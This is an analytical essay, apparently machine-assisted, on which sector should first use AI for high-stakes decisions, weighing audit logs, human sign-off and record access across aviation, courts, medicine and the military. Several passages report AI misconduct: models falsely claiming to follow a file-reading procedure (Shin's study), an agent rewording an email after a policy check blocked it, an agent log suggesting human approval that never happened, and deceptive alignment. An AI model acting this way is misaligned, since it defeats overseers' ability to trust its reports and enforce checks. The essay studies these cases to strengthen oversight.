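# Which sector should use AI for high-stakes decisions first

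## What the choice is and what an audit regime does

Courts, air traffic authorities and medical services have begun to use artificial intelligence in work where a mistake can kill someone or deprive them of their health, liberty or livelihood. Which of them should go first depends partly on the technology and partly on record-keeping, because fields differ in how well they record what happened and in who may read the records. One proposal is to start in fields such as aviation and the courts, where rules required detailed records before AI arrived, and to leave until later fields such as medicine, where privacy law restricts who may read the records.

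Suppose a government can approve only one of three uses of AI this year: drafting rulings in small-claims cases, advising air traffic controllers, or renewing prescriptions. The United States has projects similar to all three. California judges are testing an AI assistant, and the parties will not know whether it is reviewing their case, according to Mihalovich and Johnson (2026) in *Jueces de California están probando un nuevo asistente judicial con inteligencia artificial*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs US air traffic control, has extended a planning system called SMART to all 22 of its en route centers, as Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA Expands AI-Assisted Traffic Management Nationwide*. In January 2026, Utah announced a pilot in which an AI built by the company Doctronic renews prescriptions for chronic conditions. According to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription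 Renewals* (2026), the state will not enforce its unprofessional-conduct laws against Doctronic as long as the company keeps to a contract with safety and privacy terms.

The government would want to know how often each system errs and how much harm an error does. It would also want to know whether anyone will find out when a system gets a real case wrong, how soon they will find out, and whether they can stop it from happening again. Accuracy tests before launch can't settle these last questions.

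A decision is high-stakes if an error can deprive someone of life, health, liberty or livelihood. The deployment order is the order in which sectors, or tasks within them, begin to use AI for such decisions. A sector is record-rich if its rules required detailed records of decisions or operations before AI arrived. The usual examples are aviation, the courts, the military and financial trading. In a privacy-bound sector, law or professional duty restricts who may see the records.

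Medicine is bound by privacy law, but it also keeps a great many records. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, contrast healthcare with AI development, where documentation rules are vaguer and regulators enforce them less. Privacy law restricts who can read medical records far more than it restricts making them. An argument for starting outside medicine therefore has to be about access to records rather than a shortage of them.

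Decisions within a single sector also differ in their stakes. Alaska Airlines has used the Flyways system since 2021 to suggest more efficient routes to its dispatchers. In OPB's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), the captain who manages the airline's operations center says the software does not decide the route. A poor suggestion mostly wastes fuel. The airline also has to decide whether an aircraft with a faulty instrument may take off.

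The uses of AI in air traffic control vary just as widely. The FAA's *Strategic Management of Airspace, Routes, and Trajectories (SMART)* describes a planning layer that predicts traffic and recommends routes and departure times before flights leave, while controllers remain responsible for keeping aircraft apart. A September trial in Washington airspace rerouted 180 flights and saved each about ten minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel, according to BigGo Finance's *FAA Takes $875 Million AI Route Tool to All 22 Centers* (2026). These savings from a scheduling tool are not evidence that an AI could safely do the different job of advising a controller on which of two converging aircraft should climb.

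An AI in a courthouse might draft a ruling, or it might organize the papers for a hearing, a use that the federal judge Alan Albright discusses in *Judges On AI*. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* lets the AI in the state's pilot renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days but forbids it to issue a new one, handle controlled substances or change a treatment plan. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's *Requisites for AI Accountability* is compatible with drawing such distinctions, since it favors scaling obligations to a system's risks and capabilities. The government in the example has to say which advice and which drugs it means before it can rank "advising controllers" against "renewing prescriptions".

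### One wrong decision, followed through four steps

An audit regime is the set of rules, bodies and habits by which a sector records what people and machines did (capture), keeps the record (retention), reviews it (access) and acts on it (correction). It has to complete all four steps.

Suppose a patient uses an automatedRENEWAL system to renew her metformin, a diabetes drug that doctors stop when kidney function falls too low. A hospital blood test has shown that her kidneys have worsened since her last prescription. The system asks her whether anything has changed. She says no, the system approves another 90 days, and two months later she is in intensive care.

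An audit regime must first capture what information the system had, because an investigator needs this to locate the fault. If the hospital's test never reached the system, the fault lies in the design of the service, but if the system had the test and failed to use it, the fault lies in the model. These faults need different repairs, and an investigator cannot tell them apart from a log that holds only "renewal approved". The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) addresses the same problem in considering whether the Doctronic pilot should depend on access to the patient's existing health record. Public collections of AI failures often include little of this information. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, assembled 487 records of events involving AI agents, meaning systems that act through software tools, because general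 incident repositories rarely captured the mechanism of a failure.

Log retention matters because the harm took two months to appear. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days, the investigator will have none to examine. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) suggests storing logs longer wherever incidents are likelier or could be more severe, even if nobody has reported one yet. Keeping logs before anyone reports an incident is important in medicine, because a company that waits for a complaint will often have already deleted the relevant log.

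Next, someone independent has to be able to read the log. A company's own auditors can improve its product, but outsiders do not regard their work as independent, and organizations seldom share the results, as Verma and colleagues note. The log of the metformin case is full of medical detail, so the hospital or the regulator may face a legal barrier as well as a commercial one. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* proposes redacted logs for ordinary incident reports and fuller ones for investigators. Access can also fail because the person affected does not know to ask for the log, as when a litigant in California is unaware that an AI reviewed the case.

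Correction is the step at which someone with authority adds the blood test to the required inputs or suspends renewals of that drug. Until then, the next patient with failing kidneys gets the same answer. People who know about a risk may not have the power to act on it. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in April 2026 the state's Medical Licensing Board called for the immediate suspension of the pilot, which it had learned of only after it went live. The state replied that it vets each company's safety plan, and its AI office later set up a joint working group with the board. The pilot continued, and the board had no power to stop it.

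Strength at one step does not make up for weakness at another. A complete log is no use if nobody outside the company may open it, and even a regulator with full powers can't examine a log that the company has deleted. If each of the four steps worked 90% of the time, independently of the others, only about 66 of every 100 errors would reach correction (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.66).

### What an AI log can hold

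It is easier to log an AI system than a doctor's or a judge's thinking, because everything the system receives and sends passes through software. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* lists the prompts, outside information such as web pages, the model's reasoning and planned actions, and its final actions and outputs. An investigator would also want the model version and a record of the human side of the exchange.

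| Entry in the log | What it could establish in the metformin case |
|---|---|
| Inputs: instructions, the patient's answers, any outside records | Whether the blood test reached the system |
| Model version and settings | Whether a re-run today would test the same system |
| Tool calls: requests to other software, such as a patient-record database | Whether the system ever looked up kidney function |
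| Written reasoning | What grounds the model gave |
| Output | Which drug, dose and period it approved |
| What the human saw and did | Whether a doctor had the test on screen, and for how long |

Companies can easily overlook the last row because it describes a person rather than the AI. Without it, nobody can tell whether a doctor considered the case or just clicked through a queue.

A full log can be hard to read. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) points out that an agent's run may take thousands of steps, with several models working at once. Many companies do not keep full logs. Verma and colleagues describe an industry in which developers work on several projects at a time and treat documentation as optional, though the EU's AI Act now requires logs for high-risk systems.

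### The record and the system's own account

Written reasoning is the only entry that the model composes. It is the system's own account of why it acted, and it can be wrong. The software around the model records tool calls as they happen, regardless of what the model later writes about them.

In *The Compliance Gap*, Shin (2026) compared the two kinds of evidence. Shin asked six models to read fifty files one at a time. Under the default wording, the models agreed in at least 90% of sessions, but the tool-call logs showed that they did not do it in any of the 60 sessions. Typically, a model sent one batch request for the whole set. Nine people read the text of 29 pairs of sessions without seeing the logs. Fifteen items came from sessions in which the model had followed the procedure, and the majority of readers recognized none of them. Scoring from the tool-call logs was right at least 95%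 of the time.

The zero should not be applied to current systems, because the models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the behavior was easy to change. An explicit ban on batch reading raised compliance to 90% or more in four of the six models, and a single correcting message fixed the behavior in all 30 sessions where Shin tried one. The more durable finding is that only a comparison with the log exposed the problem. Shin also found that the models complied 97% of the time when asked to record a rationale for each decision. A regulator who demands reasons from an AI will therefore nearly always get them, but will learn little from that about what the system did.

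Training is one possible explanation. If it rewards a model for text that graders like, and nobody checks that text against the model's behavior, a plausible account gets the same reward as a true one. Shin groups the result with studies from 2023 to 2025 in which models' step-by-step reasoning did not match the computation that produced their answers.

Written reasoning is still useful to an auditor. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* treats it as especially important to keep because intentions often show up there before any action does. An auditor can use it as a lead and then check it against the inputs and tool calls. An audit also doesn't require anyone to fully understand the model. Verma and colleagues distinguish auditability, the capacity for independent evaluation against set standards, from explainability, which concerns making a system's workings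 understandable to people. An investigator who knows nothing about how the model weighs evidence can still establish that the blood test never arrived.

### Ground truth and human sign-off

An accurate log shows only what happened. Judging whether a decision was right also requires the ground truth, which is the fact, learned later, that settles the question. The three uses in the opening example differ in how soon that fact emerges, if it ever does. If an AI advises on keeping aircraft apart, it is usually clear within minutes whether they kept their distance. A bad renewal may take months to do harm, and the patient may turn up at a hospital where no one knows about the renewal service. In a small-claims case, the truth about who owed the money may never come out, and an appeal produces only a second judge's opinion.

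When it takes a long time to learn whether decisions were correct, the most common substitute measure is agreement with an expert. In the first five months of the Utah pilot, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations, Fierce Healthcare reports. When a physician asked for more information, a second one reviewed the case, and in 97% of cases at least one of the two found renewal appropriate. Counting either physician's approval can raise the agreement rate but can't lower it. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, though the state has begun an independent review. A more serious problem is that they judged each case on the information the AI had gathered. In the metformin case, that information contained no sign of kidney trouble, so a careful doctor would have agreed with the AI, and the error would have counted as a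 success.

All these programs rely on human sign-off as a safeguard, meaning that a person approves an AI output before it takes effect. The FAA says that its specialists validate SMART's recommendations and that controllers have the final say, but the controllers' union says the agency did not consult it on design, testing or implementation, according to BigGo Finance. In the first phase of the Utah pilot, a licensed practitioner must authorize every request.

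How much protection this gives depends on automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as monitoring a system and intervening when necessary. It warns that overseers can miss wrong outputs or fail to intervene effectively, and that badly designed oversight creates an illusion of control, in which a person is responsible for preventing harm but lacks the means to do it. A doctor with no access to the blood test is in that position.

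The Utah figures leave open whether the physicians were deferring to the AI. Agreement of 91% is consistent with both a very good system and tired reviewers who accepted its decisions with little scrutiny. There is some evidence against simple deference, since the physicians called the AI overly cautious in 31% of the cases where it declined to renew. But those disagreements all favored more approvals, and Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system accordingly. They are little evidence of whether a doctor would catch an approval that should have been a refusal. It would be better to insert known errors into the queue and count how many the reviewers stopped, or to have doctors record their own decisions before seeing the AI's.

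That test would be worth running early, because sign-off on every case is temporary in Utah. In the second phase, the company will check a 10% sample of the AI's decisions. If a renewal outside that sample is wrong, finding the error will depend on the log and on who can read it.

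## The case for starting where records are already required

If finding a bad prescription renewal depends on the log and on who can read it, a government has a reason to begin where people already keep logs and already read them. This is the records-first argument. In its strongest form it has four premises:

1. Nobody can reliably find, explain and correct an AI's errors without a record of what it did.
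2. A working system of record-keeping takes years to build, because it needs rules, staff and legal powers as well as storage.
3. Aviation, the courts, the military and financial trading already have such systems, with trained investigators, penalties for tampering and procedures for challenging what a record seems to show.
4. People in those sectors will therefore find an AI's early errors sooner and learn more from each one.

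The conclusion is that high-stakes uses of AI should begin in those sectors and reach the others later.

No author seems to have published the whole argument, though several have made parts of it, mostly while arguing for other conclusions. Corrigan, Daniels and colleagues (2024) come closest in *Governing AI with Existing Authorities*, which argues that the United States should govern AI through the agencies that already regulate each industry. They use commercial aviation as their case study because of its long use of automation and the large literature on the risks, but they never say that it should adopt AI before other sectors do.

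### Who holds which premise

The need for records has the most defenders. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Auditable Agents* that "no agent system can be accountable without auditability". They imagine a company's AI agent that looks up customer records and then sends an email. The log shows both actions, but it doesn't show that a policy check blocked an earlier version of the email, that the agent reworded it, and that a person approved the second attempt. An auditor cannot tell from this log whether the email was routine or a successful attempt to get around the check. They also prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never records, such as prior approval, nobody can decide from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many other events the log contains.

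*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) criticized AI systems for lacking traceable logs, in contrast to commercial aircraft, which have flight data recorders. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) now lists auditability among its principles for AI agents. These points are hard to dispute, although people notice a mid-air collision without a log and need one only to explain it. Nian and colleagues also recovered some information about responsibility when the ordinary logs were missing.

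The European Union's experience supports the premise that record-keeping takes years to establish. Its AI Act dates from June 2024, but the logging duty in Article 12 has not yet taken effect. According to *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026), the duty starts in December 2027 for listed uses, which include law enforcement and the administration of justice, and in August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Relevant guidance from several standards bodies was still in draft in September 2026. Once the duty applies, the logs may still be weak evidence because Article 12 does not require them to reveal tampering (*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, 2026).

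Part of that wait was a political choice, since the EU voted in June 2026 to defer the duties. The software can be quick to add, and it can also run quickly. In tests by Nian and colleagues, checking an agent's actions before they ran and writing a tamper-evident record of them added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. Institutions take longer to build. Corrigan and colleagues expect a new federal AI agency to need years to become fully funded and staffed. Murdick and Vogel (2025) estimate in *AI needs the equivalent of the 'black box' in aviation* that aviation took half a century to build the foundation of its current safety measures and technical standards. The premise is therefore much stronger for investigators and their powers than for logs.

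Shin best supports the claim that some sectors already have such systems. Cockpit voice and flight data recorders let investigators compare what pilots said with what they did. In finance, section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, a US law on corporate accounting, requires companies to keep an auditable record of how they reached financial decisions, as well as of the results. Corrigan and colleagues add that it is probably easier to teach aviation experts about AI than to teach AI experts about every industry that will use it.

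The sources cited for the records-first argument also count medicine among the fields that keep records, which is a problem for the argument. Shin's four examples of such fields are aviation, surgery, finance and law. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) names aviation, finance, nuclear systems and medicine as fields in which permission to deploy depends on records that others can inspect. Murdick and Vogel cite hospitals' mortality reports as an example of the practice they want AI companies to copy. Corrigan and colleagues report that the health department was one of the few federal regulators to respond when a 2019 executive order asked them to review their powers over AI. None of these lists of record-keeping fields includes the military. So the sources support the claim that some sectors are ready, but they don't separate those sectors from medicine, as the records-first argument requires.

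Murdick and Vogel also argue that records would let the whole industry learn from one company's failure. They want a "flight data recorder" for AI, mandatory reports of high-risk incidents, and confidential, non-punitive reports of other incidents.

A sector's detection rate, the share of real errors that investigators find and confirm, could matter a lot. Suppose, hypothetically, that investigators confirm half of an AI's errors in one sector and one in twenty in another. By the time they had confirmed ten errors, about 20 would have occurred in the first sector and about 200 in the second. If every error did the same harm, starting in the first sector would provide the same number of lessons with a tenth of the harm. But some errors do more harm than others, and a mistake in separating aircraft can kill hundreds of people. Murdick and Vogel argue from aviation's history and do not compare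 detection rates between sectors.

### What each candidate offers

Aviation is attractive because its recorders run whether or not anyone expects trouble, and the investigators who read them work for neither the airline nor the manufacturer. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026) adds that aerospace audits how components work together, while expectations for auditing whole AI systems remain underdeveloped. Auditing whole systems matters in a case like the metformin renewal, where the hospital's database and the AI might each work properly while the connection between them fails.

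*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) bases its plan for an AI recorder on the rules about access to flight recorders. Software attached to the AI agent would report the basic facts of each event, such as the time and the rule that applied, along with a digital fingerprint of the content. If the parties had agreed to it, a recorder would also keep an encrypted copy of the content, which people could open only on the agreed terms. The fingerprint would show whether a recording produced later was genuine. A clinic could use this design as easily as an airline could, so aviation's more distinctive advantage is that it has investigators who don't need the parties' consent.

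If an AI drafts a ruling or analyzes evidence in a court case, the losing side has a strong motive to look for mistakes, and a lawyer is often available to help. Judges commonly give written reasons, so the loser knows what to challenge, and a higher court can reverse the result. Prescription renewals have no comparable adversary checking them for mistakes. The courts' advantage depends on the parties knowing that an AI took part, and litigants in the California trial don't know this.

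The military keeps command logs, which record orders and when commanders gave them. It also holds after-action reviews, in which a unit discusses what happened and what to do differently. Falsifying official records is an offense under military law, and a commander can order a change without waiting for a legislature or a market to respond. In principle, one organization can therefore carry out all four steps of an audit regime, from capture to correction, but this also means that it reviews itself.

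### Whether AI is easier to audit than people

A separate argument is that an AI may be easier to examine than the person it replaces, which would make early use safer in any sector with good auditors. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2019) developed this argument for screening decisions, such as whom to hire or which defendants to jail before trial. Employers accused of discrimination may lie about their reasons or not know them. An auditor with access to an algorithm can change one fact about an applicant and see whether the answer changes, an experiment nobody can run on a hiring manager. The auditor can also inspect the algorithm's training data and the outcome its designers told it to predict. *Proxy Discrimination After Students for Fair Admissions* (2025) adds that examining human decision-makers through affidavits, testimony and tests for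 bias is almost certainly more expensive than examining a decision model.

Kleinberg and colleagues add the condition that the law must require developers to store all components of the algorithm, including its training data, and make them available for examination. They warn that without such safeguards, discrimination could become harder to detect than it is now.

They had in mind algorithms that predict a single outcome, such as a salesperson's future revenue. A language model that drafts rulings has no such simple target for an auditor to inspect. An auditor can still change one fact and rerun the model, provided the company has kept the inputs and the exact version of the model. In the metformin case, the auditor could add the missing blood test and see whether the system still approved the drug.

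*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from the research organization Forethought, gives a newer version of the claim. It calls AIs "much more auditable than humans", at least in principle, because they write out their thinking and leave a trail as they work, and other AI systems can scan these records for suspicious behavior. A scanning system could read every renewal in Utah's pilot, where the company will eventually check only a sample.

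A scanner that reads every record can still miss errors. One that relied on the models' own accounts would have passed many of Shin's sessions, and even the logs of tool calls would not include a blood test that never reached the system. The scanner may also miss the same kinds of errors as the system it checks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* gives its lowest grade for independence to an arrangement in which outside testers use the same family of models as the organization they audit.

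If AI systems produce their own records, they can do so in a clinic as well as in a control tower, which weakens the argument for starting in sectors that already require records. A defender of that argument can reply that a log helps correct errors only if someone with authority reads it, and that sectors such as aviation have had such people for decades. This is a good reply, but it makes the presence of investigators, rather than records, the reason to start in those sectors.

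### What developers gain from documentation

Companies may resist deploying AI first in the sectors with the most paperwork. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that documentation is in their interest. It cites a 1932 American case in which a court found a breach of duty because a tugboat had no working radio receiver. Tugs commonly lacked one, but the court reasoned that a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Courts can therefore hold a company to reasonable practice even where the whole industry does less. An AI developer that has documented its tests and precautions can show those records to such a court as evidence.

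Kierans and colleagues use aviation as their example of the commercial benefit of required records. Aviation's software standard, DO-178C, requires documentation throughout a program's life, and regulators can audit these records. Kierans and colleagues accept that the standard may add time and cost, but argue that it helped innovation by making liability more predictable. Murdick and Vogel expect companies to build better products if they track failures, including their competitors' failures.

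This evidence is mostly analogies with other industries, and it does not measure whether AI companies with better records pay less in damages. The benefit is also greatest for careful companies. A detailed log can prove that a developer ignored a warning, so a company that doubts its own product has an incentive to keep less detailed logs. This is a reason to require logs by law instead of relying on companies' self-interest, and sectors that already require records have a head start.

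### What the argument assumes

Starting with a sector that already requires records makes sense only if those records capture the AI's part in a decision, outsiders can read them, and someone can recognize an error. The evidence from aviation, the courts, the military and medicine has to show whether each sector meets these conditions.

Recording rules written before AI may miss what the AI contributed to a decision. A flight data recorder samples the state of the aircraft, often several times a second, but it would not necessarily show what an AI had advised a controller on the ground. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) warns that even new logs can formally comply with a logging rule and still be unable to support human oversight. Kierans and colleagues report that injured patients struggle to show whether the doctor or the AI was at fault. Investigators could face the same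 problem when a pilot has followed bad advice from an AI.

Existing records can still help test whether an AI's account of events is true. Zhao constructs a case in which a firm states that a person approves every email its AI agent sends outside the company. The agent's own log shows that a user clicked to confirm one such email, which seems to support the firm. The mail gateway shows that the email went out, but the separate server that issues permissions has no approval for it. The firm's statement is false, and only records that the agent did not write can show this. Radar tracks, court filings and pharmacy records could provide the same check on AI in their sectors, though they will seldom explain why the AI acted.

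Outsiders may be unable to read even excellent records in some of the sectors that matter here, such as the military, though access looks better in general. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) surveyed audit systems in many fields and found that all of them had some way to reach confidential information. But *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) warns that failures of military AI can go undetected in use and that classification can limit what researchers publish. Forethought adds that government contracts often forbid AI companies to retain data, and that legislatures often lack the access to check for themselves.

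Errors are hardest to recognize where people disagree about the right answer. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) examined the rules, policies and reports of New York's court system and found repeated calls for error rates and independent tests of legal AI, but neither exists. The institutions rely instead on training, checklists and approval procedures. These produce more records, but a court could complete all of them without learning how often its AI is wrong.

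## The cases for other orders

If a court can complete every checklist without learning how often its AI is wrong, records alone may be a poor guide to where a government should start. A government has at least four other options. It could start with tasks where errors are small, start where AI would do the most good, leave the state's coercive powers until last, or stop ranking sectors and apply the same record-keeping rules to every use.

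### Small, reversible errors first

On this view, the order should depend on how much harm a mistake would do, whatever the sector. An organization starts with tasks in which an error does little harm and someone can undo it, then takes on higher-stakes tasks as it gains experience.

US aviation regulators have adopted a version of this as policy. Aircraft engineers already sort functions into five classes by the effect of a failure: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Manufacturers must show more rigorously that a function is safe if its failure would be worse. Under the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, AI could come first to functions whose failure would be minor, and to experimental aircraft and small drones. The agency would use that experience to decide what proof to require for more critical functions. According to Autonomy Global's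 *Certifying the Future*, the avionics maker Collins Aerospace "started small" with a machine-learning component that calculates the best cruising altitude, where a poor answer would presumably waste fuel but harm nobody.

Will Hunt made a similar recommendation in a 2020 study based partly on industry interviews. According to Gupta's (2020) summary in *The Flight to Safety-Critical AI*, aviation companies were using automation for predictive maintenance, route planning and decision support, but not giving it full control of a flight. Hunt thought they should develop their safety standards on such tasks before moving to flight control. Crashes do so much harm that companies have very little room to experiment in the air. Regulators in different countries also have to agree on what counts as proof of safety, and they can practice on maintenance software before lives depend on their decision.

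More generally, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that safety slows AI adoption wherever mistakes are serious. They present gradual adoption mostly as something that already happens. In earlier work they had listed about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behavior to make decisions about them, such as estimating whether a defendant will reoffend. Most of these relied on decades-old statistics and a small set of hand-picked variables. More complex models are harder to test, since nobody can foresee every condition they will meet. Safety has also slowed self-driving cars. AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself for a few hours. Cars improve through a similar loop of driving, collecting data and adjusting the software, but the process has taken over two decades because developers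 could not safely put early versions on the road in large numbers.

Narayanan and Kapoor infer that a system will have to prove reliable in less critical settings long before anyone lets it make consequential decisions. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and never give it a more important job.

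Later events only partly fit this account. The FAA began with a planning tool, but Utah began with prescription renewals, and Forethought cites reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude to help with targeting in the war with Iran. Careful organizations may move step by step voluntarily, but a government that wants everyone to do so will have to require it.

However, a system's success in low-stakes work may be poor evidence of whether it will fail in high-stakes work. The FAA's planning tool, for example, never has to keep converging aircraft apart. Engineers also can't easily argue from a system's design that what worked in one task will work in another. The FAA acknowledges that when a system learns its task from data, its designers can't trace each part of it back to a requirement, as they can with ordinary software.

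A capable system might also behave well during tests and early use, then do harm once it has enough power. Researchers call this deceptive alignment. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals, use other AI to detect deception, and put defenses outside the model. These measures may be enough. If they aren't, a spotless record in minor tasks wouldn't distinguish a safe system from a deceptive one.

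People apply experience to new tasks better than machines do. An inspector who has certified a cruise-altitude calculator will know more about which tests expose faults in learned software, and can use that knowledge on a system with a different function. Hunt and the FAA base their case mainly on this kind of learning, which makes it stronger than the claim that an AI should be trusted because it has done small jobs well.

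Small errors also attract little scrutiny. Accident investigators don't look into a wasted ton of fuel, for example, so the lowest-stakes tasks may have the weakest auditing. Hunt's recommendation partly avoids this problem because it concerns aviation, where companies invest in testing without being prompted and are open about their mistakes. It orders tasks within one sector that has plentiful records, and is compatible with starting in that sector.

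It can be hard to tell in advance which errors will be small. A mistake in renewing a prescription would be trivial for most patients, but in the metformin case it led to intensive care.

### Greatest measurable benefit first

The arguments so far cover the harm AI might do but not the harm of waiting to use it. A government that wanted to save the most lives would start where AI could save the most, which often means medicine. It would also want proof of the benefit, and medicine has unusually good methods for providing it.

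Suppose a diagnostic AI would prevent 500 deaths a year and cause 50. If a government holds it back for three years while hospitals build a better audit regime, about 1,350 more people die than if it had allowed the AI at once. If the better regime then halves the deaths the AI causes, it saves 25 people a year and takes 54 years to make up for the wait. Now suppose the AI prevents only 100 deaths a year and causes 90. The three-year wait leads to 30 more deaths, but the better regime then saves 45 people a year and makes up for the wait within its first year. These figures are invented, but they show that the case for going ahead depends on knowing how large the net benefit is, not just that there is one.

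Medicine can measure the harm from an AI's errors with randomized trials, which assign patients by chance to care with or without the AI and compare the outcomes. If an AI keeps renewing drugs for people with failing kidneys, more of its patients will end up in intensive care, and a large enough trial will show the difference even if every individual case looks like bad luck. This seriously challenges the records-first argument, whose first premise is that nobody can reliably find an AI's errors without a record of what it did. A trial can show that there are too many errors without identifying any of them. Other sectors have no method as good. An army can't randomize its battles, and a court that randomized its cases would still often have no way to know which rulings were right.

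However, the benefit has to appear in actual use. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool from Epic, a medical software company, that was meant to warn doctors of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed highly accurate in internal validation, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed physicians with false alerts. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, a treatment for sepsis. During testing, the tool could therefore use a sign that a doctor already suspected the disease, but that sign was missing when a warning would have been early enough to be useful. A randomized trial would probably have revealed the failure, and the log of inputs would have helped explain it.

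Even a well-run trial can hide harm to a group. If 5% of 10,000 patients suffer a complication under ordinary care, and an AI lowers the rate to 4% for 9,000 of them but raises it to 8% for the other 1,000, total complications fall from 500 to 440. The trial is a success, although complications in the smaller group rise from 50 to 80. The FAA gives a similar example of a system that monitors pilots' health and works better for some ethnicities than for others. The agency would require the designer to show that the system works for all pilots.

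Medical researchers can meet that standard by reporting results separately for each group, provided that they enroll enough patients from each and know who belongs to which. This is harder when nobody has thought of the group. For example, some patients' blood tests may be in a hospital database that the AI can't reach, and no trial would list those patients as a group unless someone had already looked at the logs. Starting where the benefit is greatest therefore still requires records, though their main use shifts from detecting problems to explaining them.

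Ranking uses by measurable benefit also favors uses whose benefits are easy to measure. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that anyone can check whether an AI has sorted legal requests into the right areas of law, because there are correct answers. Preparing a legal filing has no single correct answer, but automating such work would change the profession far more. Courts would come late in this order partly because their gains are hard to measure, but that is only weak evidence that the gains are small.

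Delay also does harm in government services. People already ask chatbots about tax and welfare rules because the rules are complicated and governments have been slow to offer this help themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor think officials are often too cautious here, but they also cite New York City's chatbot, which evidently wasn't tested enough and told businesses to break the law.

### Coercive state powers last

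Some people think courts, police and armies should be the last to use AI for high-stakes decisions, mainly because the people affected cannot refuse it. A patient can usually turn down an AI prescription service, but a defendant, a benefits claimant or a civilian near a military target has no such choice. These people also give weight to the fact that the state using the AI holds the records and can often keep them secret. Their view contradicts the records-first argument more directly than any other view does, since under that argument a government would begin with sectors that include courts and the military.

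Many of the premises come from Forethought, which argues that the existing checks on military, intelligence, surveillance and police powers are weak, and that AI could remove some of them. One such check is that governments need people to carry out their orders. In 2024, South Korean military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought thinks this probably prevented a greater catastrophe. Software doing their jobs might have obeyed. The slowness of large bureaucracies has also limited what leaders can impose on a country. Making the AI more accurate or more obedient would not help, because the danger is an AI that perfectly serves someone staging a coup.

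Forethought prefers safeguards that don't significantly slow government adoption of AI, arguing that a democracy also has to survive foreign competition, and it does not conclude that governments should wait. It wants the United States to log government use of AI comprehensively and treat the logs as federal records. It also wants software to flag suspicious AI behavior to oversight bodies, national security whistleblowers to be able to go to Congress, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to have more capacity to examine AI in national security. For autonomous weapons, it suggests limiting how much force any one person can command and requiring several people to authorize an action.

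It also supports more use of AI by judges and legislators, so that they can keep up with an executive branch that uses it. This complicates the case for holding back all coercive institutions together, because if police and armies adopt AI regardless, courts without it may be less able to restrain them. But someone could consistently support using AI to search a police department's logs and oppose using it to decide a case.

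Other organizations do call for bans on particular uses. Amnesty International's *Risk profiling systems used to identify potential offenders* (2026) calls for a ban on systems used in crime control, migration and the detection of social security fraud to assess whether someone is likely to break a law or rule. The ban would apply even where a human makes the final decision. Until legislatures pass it, the report calls on authorities to stop using such systems and halt their development, production and sale.

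Amnesty objects partly on scientific grounds, arguing that the data needed to predict crime or fraud accurately does not exist and never will, so developers use substitutes. They treat being arrested again as evidence of reoffending, and honest mistakes on benefit claims as evidence of fraud. Since the police and benefits offices have watched some groups more closely than others, the software learns to flag people in those groups more often. Sweden suspended a benefits-fraud system in November 2025 after investigations found that it wrongly and disproportionately flagged marginalized people, according to Computer Weekly's *Amnesty calls for ban on AI risk-profiling systems* (2026). The civil liberties group Statewatch and its partners have also called for a ban on "predictive" policing systems, as eucrim's *Comparative Report Calls for Ban on "Predictive Policing" Systems* reports.

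In the military sector, campaigners have concentrated on autonomous weapons, which use sensors to select and attack targets without human input. Human Rights Watch warns in *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) that police forces are likely to use them too. It renewed its call for a treaty in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), just before a United Nations conference that November.

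These groups want bans, which go further than putting coercive uses last. If Amnesty is right that nobody can predict fraud from the available data, even a perfect log would only document the failure. Someone who only wants coercive uses to come last has to say what would eventually allow them, and the most likely answer is that an outsider could read the records and stop the system. The bans are also narrower than the general view, since a law against risk profiling would still let a court use AI to draft small-claims rulings.

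The usual reply is that rivals will not wait. The UN conference on a convention that restricts certain conventional weapons ended on November 21 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. The convention works by consensus among 128 states, and opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers blocked such an agreement, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that support a binding agreement or are open to negotiating one. Experts will instead spend 2027 and 2028 drafting a text, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. The Swiss ambassador who chaired the conference defended the outcome as a significant step forward, while the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted it.

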